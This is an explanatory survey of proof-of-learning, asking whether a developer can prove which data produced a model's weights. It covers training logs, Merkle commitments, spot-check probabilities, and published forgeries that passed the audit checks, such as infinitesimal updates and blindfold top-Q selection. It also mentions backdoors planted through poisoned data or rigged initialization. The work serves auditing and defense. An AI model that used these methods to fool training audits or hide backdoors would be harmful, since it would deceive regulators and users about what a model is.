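# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training records: can a developer prove which data produced a model's weights?

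## What it means to show that weights came from declared data

A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. It starts with random values, runs the network on a small batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with the next batch, often for tens of thousands of steps or more, and finally produces a file of weights. Researchers in verifiable training study how the developer who ran this process could convince an auditor who does not trust the developer that the file came from a stated dataset (the declared data) by a stated recipe. Schemes for doing this are often called proof-of-learning, a term that dates from 2021, or proof-of-training-data. The second term comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models'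 Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), where it means any protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor of which data produced a set of weights.

Customers and regulators want proof of what data a model was trained on, and rival states may one day want it too. An auditor who knows the training data can choose tests to match it, for instance by testing a model's ability to write cyber-exploits if the data includes many texts on the subject. But a developer who reports its own data can falsify the report. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers governments that enforce rules on companies' training runs and governments that check on each other. He assumes a developer is willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. A good chance of detection may therefore be enough to deter it.

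### What the weights reveal about their data

A model's weights file doesn't list the documents used to train it. A developer could train on an undeclared dataset, an employee could slip a few hundred examples into one stage of training, or an intruder could edit the weights on a server shortly before release. In each case, the developer's declaration of its training data could stay the same.

A model's weights hold statistical traces of its training data. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that estimates the mixture of sources in a training set from the weights alone, and reports a mean absolute error of 0.046 on the language model BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2-Small. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to pick out public web documents that would have had a similar effect. On a news-classification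 task, training on these documents gave 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly chosen documents and an expert benchmark of 88%. These reconstructions are useful, but they are not records of what the developer used, because a document with a similar effect may not be the one in the training set, and an estimate that is off by five or ten percentage points will not reveal a few hundred extra texts.

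Membership inference tests whether one given text was in the training set, typically by looking for unusually low error on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks* that this cannot serve as proof. A convincing test needs a known false-alarm rate, which requires knowing how often the test would flag the text on models trained without it. That rate stays unknown because outsiders don't know the exact training set and retraining a large model without the text is expensive. They think that specially planted or watermarked texts, and texts that a model can reproduce, can support sound proofs. All of these methods show that a particular text was used in training, but an auditor worried about undeclared data has no particular text to test.

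Tests of the finished model's behaviour have a similar gap. *OVIG* (2026) points out that a provider can skip part of the work or make small targeted changes while maintaining the model's general performance and preserving any watermark.

Publishing a model's weights, data and code does not prove that the weights came from that data. With open-source software, a user can rebuild the program from the published code and compare the result with the distributed program bit by bit. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) find in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that language models have no practical equivalent, even when all three are public. Retraining is too expensive for nearly everyone, and it would almost certainly produce different weights. The evidence therefore has to come from records made during training.

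### Training as a chain of updates

One step of training is a function:

W(t+1) = update(W(t), batch, settings, seed)

Here W(t) is the weights after step t, the batch is the data for that step, the settings include the learning rate, and the seed determines every random choice. If an auditor knows the starting weights and the batches, and every link of the chain is correct, then the final weights are correct too. The form of the chain also lets an auditor test one link without repeating those before it, given saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, on either side. In a spot check, the auditor re-runs the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the record. The full record, including the checkpoints, data order, code, settings and seeds, is the training log.

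The formula leaves something out. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (the computed directions of change) and one of their squares, and the next update depends on both. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for auditing fine-tuning, list what a checkpoint must hold if training is to resume exactly:

- the weights;
- both running averages;
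- the state of the random number generator;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the optimizer's step counters;
- the position in the data.

If a checkpoint omits any part of the training state, the re-run can take a different path even though the saved weights look plausible. Saving the full state takes more storage. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained so that outsiders could re-run any step. Each weight takes two bytes and its two running averages take four bytes each, so a full checkpoint is about five times the size of the weights alone.

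The log has to specify the actual sequence of data and random draws, because the seed alone does not determine it. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different random sequences from the same seed, and that ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of chips changes.

The starting weights need the same care. Shavit notes that a developer could trivially forge a record by declaring that the final weights were the random initialization and that no training had happened yet. To prevent this, he would require the developer to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known generator, so that the auditor can repeat the process. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a subtler danger. For a restricted class of networks with a frozen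 random first layer, it shows how a developer can plant a secret vector that barely changes the output when added to any input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs, and even someone with all the weights can hardly tell the altered network from a normal one. The developer can declare the data and every update truthfully, since the attack changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn. The class does not cover language models as companies build them now, but the result is a good reason not to let the developer freely choose the starting weights.

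If an insider slightly edits the weights after step 40,000, every later step can still be a correct computation from the altered weights. The log then contains exactly one false link, even though all the later checkpoints differ from what they would have been.

A log is of little use if the developer can rewrite it once the checks begin. The standard defence is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset is therefore committed to that dataset, and can reveal it later or show it only to an auditor, but cannot swap in other data. An outsider could test guesses against a bare hash, so Xia and colleagues mix 256 random bits into each record before hashing. They also include each record's hash in the next record,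 so that nobody can change or reorder records without breaking every later hash. A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. The developer hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single string, the root, remains. To prove that one record out of 100,000 belongs under the root, the developer shows that record and 17 other hashes. A developer can still hash a fabricated log as easily as a genuine one, so the commitment shows only that the log has not changed since it was made, not that its records are true.

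### Why two honest runs differ

Re-running a step may not settle whether a link is correct. The re-run usually gives slightly different numbers even when everyone is honest, because computers round after each addition.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips round in binary, with the same effect. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

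Every training step contains enormous numbers of such sums, which chips split up to work in parallel. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) attributes the differences in results between types of graphics processor to this splitting. Chips with different numbers and sizes of computing units divide a matrix multiplication differently, and their caches affect when each piece finishes, so they add in different orders. Results also differ because successive generations of NVIDIA's matrix units truncate and store intermediate sums differently, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

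The discrepancies are tiny at first, but they grow because each step starts from the result of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. An auditor who repeated an entire honest run on other hardware would therefore get different weights, and could not tell from the mismatch whether anyone had cheated.

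The auditor can re-run short stretches of training and accept differences up to a tolerance, set at the largest difference that hardware noise could explain. Or the developer can control the order and rounding of every operation, so that training is bitwise reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from the "deterministic mode" of ordinary training software, which guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same environment, while an auditor usually has a different machine.

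### Four statements in one

"These weights came from this data" bundles together four statements, and evidence for one of them can leave the rest open.

1. Training on the declared data, by the declared recipe, can produce these weights.
2. No other data and no direct edit contributed to them.
3. The weights that the auditor checked are the weights that the developer deploys.
4. The declared data is itself harmless.

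Showing that a dataset can produce a model's weights does not show that nothing else contributed to them. Choi and colleagues account for this difference in their definition. They consider a developer that trained on a dataset D\* and got weights W\*, but declares another dataset D. A sound protocol accepts honest reports with high probability and rejects any such false report with high probability, whatever feasible computation went into making it. They derive two requirements from this definition. Faithfulness means that an auditor can detect checkpoints that the reported training would not have produced. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset and recipe that would honestly lead to the same weights. Otherwise, every step in the log might pass inspection even though the run it describes never took place. The developer has advantages that someone who stole the weights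 would lack, since it knows the true history and may be willing to use more computation for the forgery than for the original training.

Evidence that a model trained on the declared data does not rule out that it also trained on other data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make this objection to methods that look for a model's temporary memory of recent batches, since a model can show all the expected signs of the declared batches and still have trained on undeclared ones in between. Their own system has the stricter aim of showing that there were no undeclared updates.

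Deployment is a separate computation and needs separate evidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore has two checks. The first covers training, from a trusted starting model to a final checkpoint, and establishes a hash of the weights. The second checks that an answer came from weights with that hash. Anyone who downloads a model can compare hashes. For a model behind an online interface, Zingg and colleagues list only outside tests, such as comparing its responses with a behavioural fingerprint or repeating published benchmarks.

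Most of these schemes do not try to show that the declared data is harmless. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. Even if someone finds the documents, the developer can reply that a stranger put them on the web. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the developer has committed to, and Donaghy and colleagues concede that their audit does not remove biases from a model. The audit does tell the auditor where to look, which is a real gain, but even the dataset for OPEN-1B, a small model, has 332 million documents.

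An auditor should put all four statements to every scheme. A mathematically perfect proof of one may do nothing for another.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Re-running all of the training takes as much computation as the original run. Choi and colleagues observe that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Most practical schemes therefore re-run only a sample of the training.

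Call a step bad if its logged result does not follow from its logged inputs, and let the auditor select each step for re-running independently with probability p. One bad step escapes with probability 1 - p, and k bad steps all escape with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of hitting at least one is

1 - (1 - p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 1% if there is one, 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. These chances don't depend on the length of the run, but the number of re-runs does, since 1% of a million steps is 10,000. If the auditor instead draws a fixed number of steps, the chances are slightly higher when there is more than one bad step. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 steps out of 200 gives a 5.00%, 22.83% or 40.85% chance of finding at least one bad step when there are 1, 5 or 10. The formula with p = 5% gives 5%, 22.6% and 40.1%.

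These numbers hold only under conditions that a dishonest developer will try to break. The developer must commit to the log before the draw, so that the bad steps can't be changed afterwards, and must not be able to predict which steps will be drawn. The re-run must also detect the bad steps it reaches. If the tolerance is so loose that the re-run detects each bad step only half the time, independently of the others, the 95% chance of detection with 300 bad steps falls to 78%.

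Clustering the bad steps reduces the chance of detection even more. Most logs do not hold a checkpoint for every step; the OPEN-1B release has one every 100 steps. If 300 consecutive bad steps fill three of the intervals between checkpoints, an auditor who checks 1% of the intervals has about a 3% chance of finding a bad step, for the same amount of re-running.

By the same formula, an auditor must check about 26% of the run to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of 10 bad steps, and 95% of the run if there is only one, such as a direct edit of the weights. Choi and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that an efficient auditor is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points, and they aim their tests at deviations affecting a substantial fraction of the data.

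## The 2021 proof-of-learning log and how it is checked

Proof-of-learning, which combines a training log with spot checks, takes its name and basic design from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). A year earlier, Christian Berghoff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had proposed a similar record for training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

### The 2020 hash tree

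Berghoff's *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a scheme for exposing attackers who slip crafted examples into a training set. The developer builds a Merkle tree and signs its root. The leaves hold everything an auditor needs to repeat the training: the network's design, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimizer, the random seeds, a hash of every training example, the order of the examples and the starting weights. The auditor checks the signature, recomputes the root and repeats the training. Berghoff assumes that these contents fully determine the result, so the auditor's final weights must match the developer's exactly.

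A second version of the tree also holds checkpoints, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole training run. The auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, and the developer discloses only the data for those. Berghoff calculates that if an attacker falsifies five of a log's 2,500 intervals and the auditor checks 50, the attacker escapes detection about 90% of the time.

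Five intervals may be enough for an effective attack, because the attacker can also lie about the number of steps in an interval. An interval logged with a normal number of steps could contain far more, with a large amount of poisoned data. The auditor could respond by favouring intervals with unusually large weight changes when choosing which to check. Berghoff points out that the attacker could then alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several intervals.

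### Stolen models and outsourced training

Jia and colleagues designed their log for two situations. In one, someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The real developer can settle the dispute in court by producing the log, which the thief doesn't have. In the other, a model's owner pays outside workers to do parts of the training and wants to know that the weights they return are not junk. Each worker hands over a log, which the owner audits. In both cases, a valid log should show that its maker did the computation correctly.

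The 2021 proof-of-learning log is meant to work with training as companies already do it, on ordinary chips that introduce rounding noise. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, whereas Berghoff requires an exact match.

The log has four parts:

- the weights after every k steps;
- the indices of the examples in every batch;
- a hash of the data in every batch, which Jia and colleagues call a signature;
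- the settings, including the network's design, loss function, optimizer and learning rate.

The hashes matter most when the dataset is private and the auditor sees only selected batches. They stop a dishonest developer from waiting to see which batches are selected and then making up data to fit the logged weights. The developer also encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it. Signing the encrypted log and publishing it with a timestamp prevents a thief who copies the file from claiming to have published it first.

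Jia and colleagues write their equations for plain gradient descent, which has no running averages to save. Berghoff's tree has a place for them.

### How the auditor checks the log

The auditor first checks the starting weights. If training began from scratch, they should look like random draws from the distribution the developer declared, which must be on a public list of standard choices. The auditor applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer. For each possible value, the test compares the share of the layer's weights below it with the share the declared distribution predicts, and takes the largest gap. If the gap in any layer is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the log fails.

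This test stops a thief from presenting stolen weights as a lucky initialization and adding a few steps of training. On average, it rejected one network after seven training steps and another after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. It can only show that the initial weights are spread as random values would be, not that the developer drew them at random. Generating them from a short seed, as Shavit proposes, leaves the developer less room to manipulate them.

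Many models start from the weights of an earlier model, which then needs its own log, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. Each additional log raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest log passes 95% of the time, all five logs in an honest chain pass only about 77% of the time.

Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved in each interval, ranks the intervals within each epoch (one pass through the dataset) by that distance, and re-runs the Q largest. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, checks the hash of the data, performs the k logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The interval passes if

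d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

Here W′ is the auditor's result, W is the logged checkpoint, d is a distance measure and δ is the tolerance. One failure is enough to reject the log.

Jia and colleagues choose the largest updates because honest training proceeds in small steps, while a forged log is likely to contain a jump. They tested this by forging a log, as someone who had stolen a model might. They fine-tuned a finished model for one epoch, trained a fresh network for some number of steps, and joined the two records. Every step in the combined log was genuine except the one from the fresh network to the finished model. That step was far larger than any honest one, so an auditor who checked only the largest step in each epoch would have found it. An auditor who re-ran the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

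A forger who knows Q can work out which updates are largest, and therefore which ones the auditor will check, before submitting the log. Berghoff had warned that nobody should know the selection in advance. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger could take Q genuine steps in each epoch with a huge learning rate, so that the auditor checks those and never reaches the false ones. They suggest increasing Q, adding some random checks, or regularly testing the model's performance, which such large steps would probably harm. Several of the same researchers later carried out an attack of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They argue that a good selection rule would have to consider how updates depend on each other, since the size of one update is no evidence that the others are valid.

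### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest re-run and well below the distance between two unrelated models. Jia and colleagues measured both on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, and each run lasted 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). They also trained the same network twice with different starting weights and batch orders, and used the distance between the results as a reference. The table gives their re-run errors for ResNet-20 as a fraction of this reference distance, using Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between weights).

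| What the auditor re-runs | Error as a fraction of the reference distance |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from the logged weights | 0.001 |
| All 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| All 78,000 steps, in the software's deterministic mode | 0.569 |

Re-running the complete training from the same starting weights with the same batches produced weights almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated model. Deterministic mode reduced this error, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and brought no such improvement for ResNet-50. Re-running shorter intervals between checkpoints worked better. Even one checkpoint per epoch gave a lower error on CIFAR-10 than the full re-run in deterministic mode.

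For single steps, the auditor has a lot of room to set the tolerance between 0.001 and 1. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few training updates, or an acceptable range set by law. The reference distance is a poor guide to the tolerance because it measures how far apart two complete runs end up, and honest training covers only a small part of that distance in one interval.

If the tolerance is a tenth of the reference distance, a forger who finds data that barely moves the weights could space false checkpoints almost one tolerance apart. About ten intervals would then connect a random start to a stolen model. Fang and colleagues explain that the attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) exploited this kind of slack.

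The original scheme also uses one tolerance for the whole run, on the assumption that the noise has the same distribution at every step. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification, since a tolerance that suits one stage of training may be too loose at another. They prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest updates. For an assumed distribution of forged updates, each step also has a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a given limit. If the smallest tolerance is above the largest, no tolerance meets both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate the best value, because the noise depends on the developer's hardware and software.

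Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the size of the update. The difference between the logged update and the re-run update must be shorter than both updates. The two updates and their difference form a triangle, and the shortest side is opposite the smallest angle, which is less than 60 degrees, so updates that pass this test must point within 60 degrees of each other. This rule stopped all the attacks they examined, including their own, but they have no proof that it would stop others.

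### Storage against checking

One copy of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights takes about 1.1 MB at four bytes per weight. Saving a checkpoint every epoch, which developers often do anyway, takes about 216 MB over the run, while saving one at every step would take 84 GB. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by keeping two bytes per weight, with little additional error. They also considered storing hashes instead of weights, but then the auditor couldn't tell noise from fraud.

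"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" emphasises that saving one checkpoint per epoch keeps the error well below the reference distance without any extra storage. But each epoch then has only one interval, so an auditor who re-runs the interval with the largest weight change in each epoch has to re-run the entire training. In general, if an epoch has S steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, and the auditor re-runs Q intervals per epoch, then the log takes S/k times the usual storage and the auditor re-runs a fraction Qk/S of the training. The product of the two is Q, so for a given Q, halving the storage doubles the amount of training the auditor has to re-run. With Q = 1, the developer has to store 100 times as many checkpoints as usual for the auditor to re-run only 1% of the training.

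The same fraction affects how much private data the auditor sees. Jia and colleagues calculate the chance that a given example appears in at least one checked interval over E epochs as

1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E

For the paper's 200-epoch runs with Q = 1, this comes to 40% with a checkpoint at every step and 99.8% with a checkpoint every 12 steps. In the second case, an auditor who re-runs about 3% of the training would see nearly the whole dataset. A developer who goes through the data only once discloses much less, because the formula then gives Qk/S.

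### Why a forged log should be expensive

Jia and colleagues define security in terms of cost. A dishonest forgery is a log that passes the checks and costs less than the original training. They assume a thief who has the final weights, the dataset and all the settings, but not the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the batch order. They consider four kinds of forgery:

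| Kind of forgery | What the thief submits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the developer's log, recreated by training | Hardware noise makes the same path practically unrepeatable |
| Stochastic | A different but valid log that ends in the same weights | Working backwards costs at least as much as training |
| Structurally correct | An invalid log that passes the checks | The largest updates include the false jump |
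| Distillation-based | A valid log for an altered model that performs about as well | The log needs a legitimate starting point |

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" models hardware noise as a small independent random error at each training step. Entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about the training path, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially, and a thief has practically no chance of reproducing the original path by retraining.

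A thief who would accept any valid path to the stolen weights could try to work backwards. One step of gradient descent is

W(t) = W(t-1) - η × gradient at W(t-1)

where η is the learning rate. Going forwards, the developer knows W(t-1), computes the gradient once and subtracts. Going backwards, the thief knows W(t) and needs W(t-1), but the gradient depends on the very weights that are missing. There is no known formula for solving this in a deep network, so the thief has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess and correct it. Each guess costs as much as a step of ordinary training, so reversing every step costs at least as much as the training did. In the experiments, it took at least about ten times as many gradient computations.

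The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger backward steps. On LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, errors grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001, which made the logs invalid. The backward path must also end at weights that look random. When Jia and colleagues trained networks for 50 steps and then reversed 50 steps, the resulting weights failed the initialization test by a wide margin.

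This evidence concerns one method of attack. Jia and colleagues only conjecture how much computation an attack needs, and their conjecture covers only attacks that solve the backward equation numerically. Fang and colleagues argue that a general guarantee would require knowing whether having a network's final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid path to them, which is an open problem in the theory of learning.

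### Thieves and dishonest developers

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. They would use the 2021 log to verify that a company had trained on no other dataset, though they note that no method of choosing which training intervals to check has a formal security guarantee. Even a perfect guarantee of the kind Jia and colleagues sought would not be enough to rule out the use of other datasets.

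Suppose a developer trains on undeclared data and then wants to forge a log that leads from an innocent dataset to the same weights. Proof-of-learning would guarantee that forging this log takes at least as much computation as the original training. That defeats a thief, who stole the model to avoid that computation, but the developer has already done it once, has the chips, and may be willing to do it again to hide a violation. Jia and colleagues call a log forged with this much computation an "honest spoof", because having the weights saves the forger nothing. It would still deceive a verifier about which data was used, so Choi and colleagues put no limit on the forger's compute budget except feasibility.

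Since the developer has the true checkpoints, it may not need to forge a whole training path. It can submit the real log but omit a few of the examples it trained on in one interval. Checking the largest updates suits the case of a thief, whose log has to reach the stolen weights somehow. A developer's hidden change can be smaller than the honest updates around it, in which case an auditor who re-runs only the Q largest updates won't check it.

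## Forged logs that passed proof-of-learning checks

Jia and colleagues had found no way to forge a training log with less computation than training the model. Also in 2021, Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they had forged logs that passed the checks in less time than training took. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original scheme, replied in 2022 that one of these forgeries did not work and that another worked only with settings a careful auditor would refuse. They then presented two forgeries of their own that took less computation. Both groups agreed that a forger could fool the original checks but disagreed about which weakness was responsible.

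### The forgeries of 2021

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the same technique on training images so that the training in the log would appear to produce a stolen model. Like Jia and colleagues, they assumed that the thief has the dataset and can modify it.

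Zhang, Liu and colleagues' Attack I used altered images to produce one large jump to the stolen weights at the end of a short, genuine training run. The attack failed. On ResNet-20, the auditor's re-run differed from the logged weights by 0.28 of the reference distance (the distance between two separately trained models), compared with 0.03 for a genuine log. The researchers called this attack a strawman and focused on two others.

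Attacks II and III exploit the fixed tolerance. In both, the forger spaces checkpoints less than one tolerance apart and alters images so that they barely move the weights. The forger also chooses starting weights that are unusually close to the stolen model. These can still pass the initialization test because it does not check which weight has which value.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on three image-recognition networks with a checkpoint every 100 steps. For the two CIFAR datasets, the auditor re-ran either the largest of the three intervals in each epoch or all three. The forged logs had smaller re-run errors than honest logs, so a stricter fixed tolerance would have rejected the honest logs first. The table shows how many steps a forged log could have and still pass while taking less time to produce than training. The shortest forging times are estimates that assume time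 grows in proportion to the number of steps.

| Network and data | Steps, Attack II | Lowest cost relative to training | Steps, Attack III | Lowest cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 to 6,000 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 76% | 1,500 to 4,000 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 500 to 3,000 | 17% | 500 to 18,000 | 3% |

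Hardware noise helped the forger because the verifier had to allow for it. For ResNet-50, an honest re-run of 100 steps could end up a third of the reference distance away from the logged weights, so any fixed tolerance had to be at least that wide to avoid rejecting honest runs.

An auditor who knew the original dataset could defeat these attacks by checking it for changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore consider a dispute in which the auditor doesn't know the dataset, such as one between two hospitals that shared data. Because the auditor might still notice that one party's images were altered copies of the other's, the researchers trained the original model on one half of CIFAR-10 and forged the log with the other half. The forged log still passed, so the auditor would have accepted a false account of which data produced the model.

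### The reply and two cheaper forgeries

Fang and colleagues couldn't get Attack I to work either. They suggest that altered images can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 values that vary continuously. But a training batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, more than the update, so the failed experiments are better evidence against the attack than this comparison is.

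Fang and colleagues got Attack II to work only when the interval between checkpoints was long. On CIFAR-100, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had used an interval of k = 100 steps and, according to Fang and colleagues, a tolerance of 0.1, which lets the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues reduced k to 10 and the tolerance to 0.01, the attack no longer converged. They object that the attack lets the forger choose k, when the auditor should choose it. This criticism is fair, but an interval of 100 steps was stricter than the one checkpoint per epoch that Jia and colleagues had suggested.

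The two groups also disagree about how much computation Attack II takes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count each round of altering a batch as three gradient computations. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found each round equivalent to about 14. At that rate, with ten rounds per batch, a forgery of more than about 540 steps would take more computation than training, but a forgery needs at least 1,000 steps to pass on CIFAR-10. The running times that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured put that limit at 4,000 steps. Fang and colleagues still accept that forging can take less computation than training.

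Fang and colleagues also tested two forgeries of their own that don't depend on this dispute, using the same networks and datasets as Jia and colleagues. The forger knows the tolerance, the number of checks and the rule for choosing them, but can't control k and doesn't need the training data.

The infinitesimal update attack exploits the use of one fixed tolerance for every step. An honest update is normally much longer than the tolerance, so a re-run that ends within the tolerance confirms roughly how far the weights moved and in which direction. But if the logged and re-run updates are both far shorter than the tolerance, the difference between them is within the tolerance even if they point in opposite directions. The forged log therefore describes training that hardly moves the weights. With a tolerance of 0.008, it passed on both networks even when the auditor re-ran every interval.

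This forgery involves no training. According to Fang and colleagues, it needs at most one forward pass (running the network on a batch without computing gradients) for each interval between checkpoints. A step of honest training takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so with a checkpoint every ten steps, the forgery takes at most about 3% of the computation used in training. Shortening the checkpoint interval defeated Attack II but does not stop this forgery.

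Jia and colleagues had foreseen the blindfold top-Q attack, in which the forger draws the auditor's checks to Q genuine but unusually large updates in each epoch. In tests with Q = 5, the auditor selected the genuine updates every time. The forger has to perform only the training that the auditor will re-run. With five checks per epoch and a checkpoint every ten steps, that is 13% of the training, and creating the other checkpoints raises the computation needed to about 16% of that for the full training. Under this selection rule, checking fewer updates reduces the forger's work as well as the auditor's.

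### What Fang and colleagues proved and what remains open

Fang and colleagues asked whether better rules could make proof-of-learning provably secure. They proved that each training step has a smallest tolerance at which the auditor accepts a chosen share of honest updates, such as 99%. At zero tolerance, the auditor accepts practically none. As the tolerance grows, the accepted share rises without jumps, so there must be a smallest tolerance at which it reaches 99%. The proof assumes that hardware noise varies continuously, and it covers most common ways of measuring distance. How to calculate this tolerance is an open question, and so is whether a forger could still get past a check that used it.

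A scheme that checks only some of the steps needs a second assumption. Fang and colleagues call a subset of the steps representative if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the log contains any, so checking that subset is as good as checking every step. They assume that representative subsets smaller than the whole log exist, but they have no general method for finding one. The requirement is demanding because if a log has only one invalid step, the subset must contain it.

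The third open question is whether knowing a model's final weights reduces the computation needed to produce a valid log, in which every step is genuine. Fang and colleagues proved two conditions that any method of doing so must meet. If the computation needed for honest training varies little between runs, the method must mostly produce logs that honest training would rarely produce, which might help an auditor recognise them. The method must also be more efficient than repeating honest training until one run happens to need unusually little computation. If the computation per run typically varies by 5% around its average, a forger would need at least about 109 honest runs for a two-thirds chance of getting a log that took half the average. Neither result rules out a more efficient method.

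No such method worked in Fang and colleagues' experiments. They tried to train a fresh network towards a known set of final weights by reordering the training data, but updates from every individual example moved it further away. With synthetic data, moving closer to the target tended to conflict with training the model properly. A modified optimizer brought the weights steadily closer, but they were still far from the target after as much computation as honest training uses. Fang and colleagues believe that no low-computation method currently exists for deep networks, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't prove this.

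They conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure, but they didn't show that every possible scheme must fail.

### Repairing the checks

Fang and colleagues' proposed scaled tolerance closes the gap that both the infinitesimal updates and Attack II exploit. An honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so small updates alone didn't cause false alarms. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had considered a tolerance that becomes stricter later in training, but pointed out that a forger could place the later checkpoints closer together.

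The scaled tolerance accepts a difference almost as long as the update itself, so a developer could add a false component half the size of the honest update at every step and still pass. The blindfold log would also pass if the auditor continued to re-run only the largest updates, because those are genuine.

The auditor can catch the blindfold forgery by choosing intervals at random after the developer has committed to the log. With five genuine intervals out of 39 in each epoch, a randomly chosen interval is false 87% of the time. If the auditor checks one per epoch for 200 epochs, with a tolerance that detects false updates, the forgery has practically no chance of passing. Random selection is still unlikely to catch a log with only one false interval.

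Separate controls are needed to limit a forger's choice of starting weights and data. Shavit's short seed prevents a forger from arranging the starting weights to resemble the final model, and Choi and colleagues go further by deriving seeds from the data. Fang and colleagues also recommend keeping the original scheme's data commitments and timestamps. But a timestamp wouldn't stop a developer from making a false claim about its own model, because the developer could easily be the first to register.

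Data commitments protect against altered images if the developer makes them before training. But they don't prevent the infinitesimal update attack, which works with any data, including random values. Bitwise reproducible training, like that of OPEN-1B, removes the tolerance that these forgeries exploit.

### Making honesty pay

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, aim only to make honest training more profitable than cheating, not to detect every forgery. Their scheme is for a blockchain, a shared public record, on which developers earn rewards for training models. The developer hashes the weights after each stage of training and posts all the hashes when training ends. The auditor then re-runs some stages chosen at random. A seed derived from the previous block and the developer's identity fixes every random choice in training, so the results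 should match exactly. Different machines may still round differently, so Zhao and colleagues suggest high precision and a very small tolerance.

They prove that even without a penalty for cheating, the number of checks needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of stages. Their formula requires 16 checks for 1,000 stages if the reward is twice the cost of training, the auditor is trustworthy and no other developers compete for the reward. If a developer caught cheating also pays a penalty equal to the reward, one check is enough.

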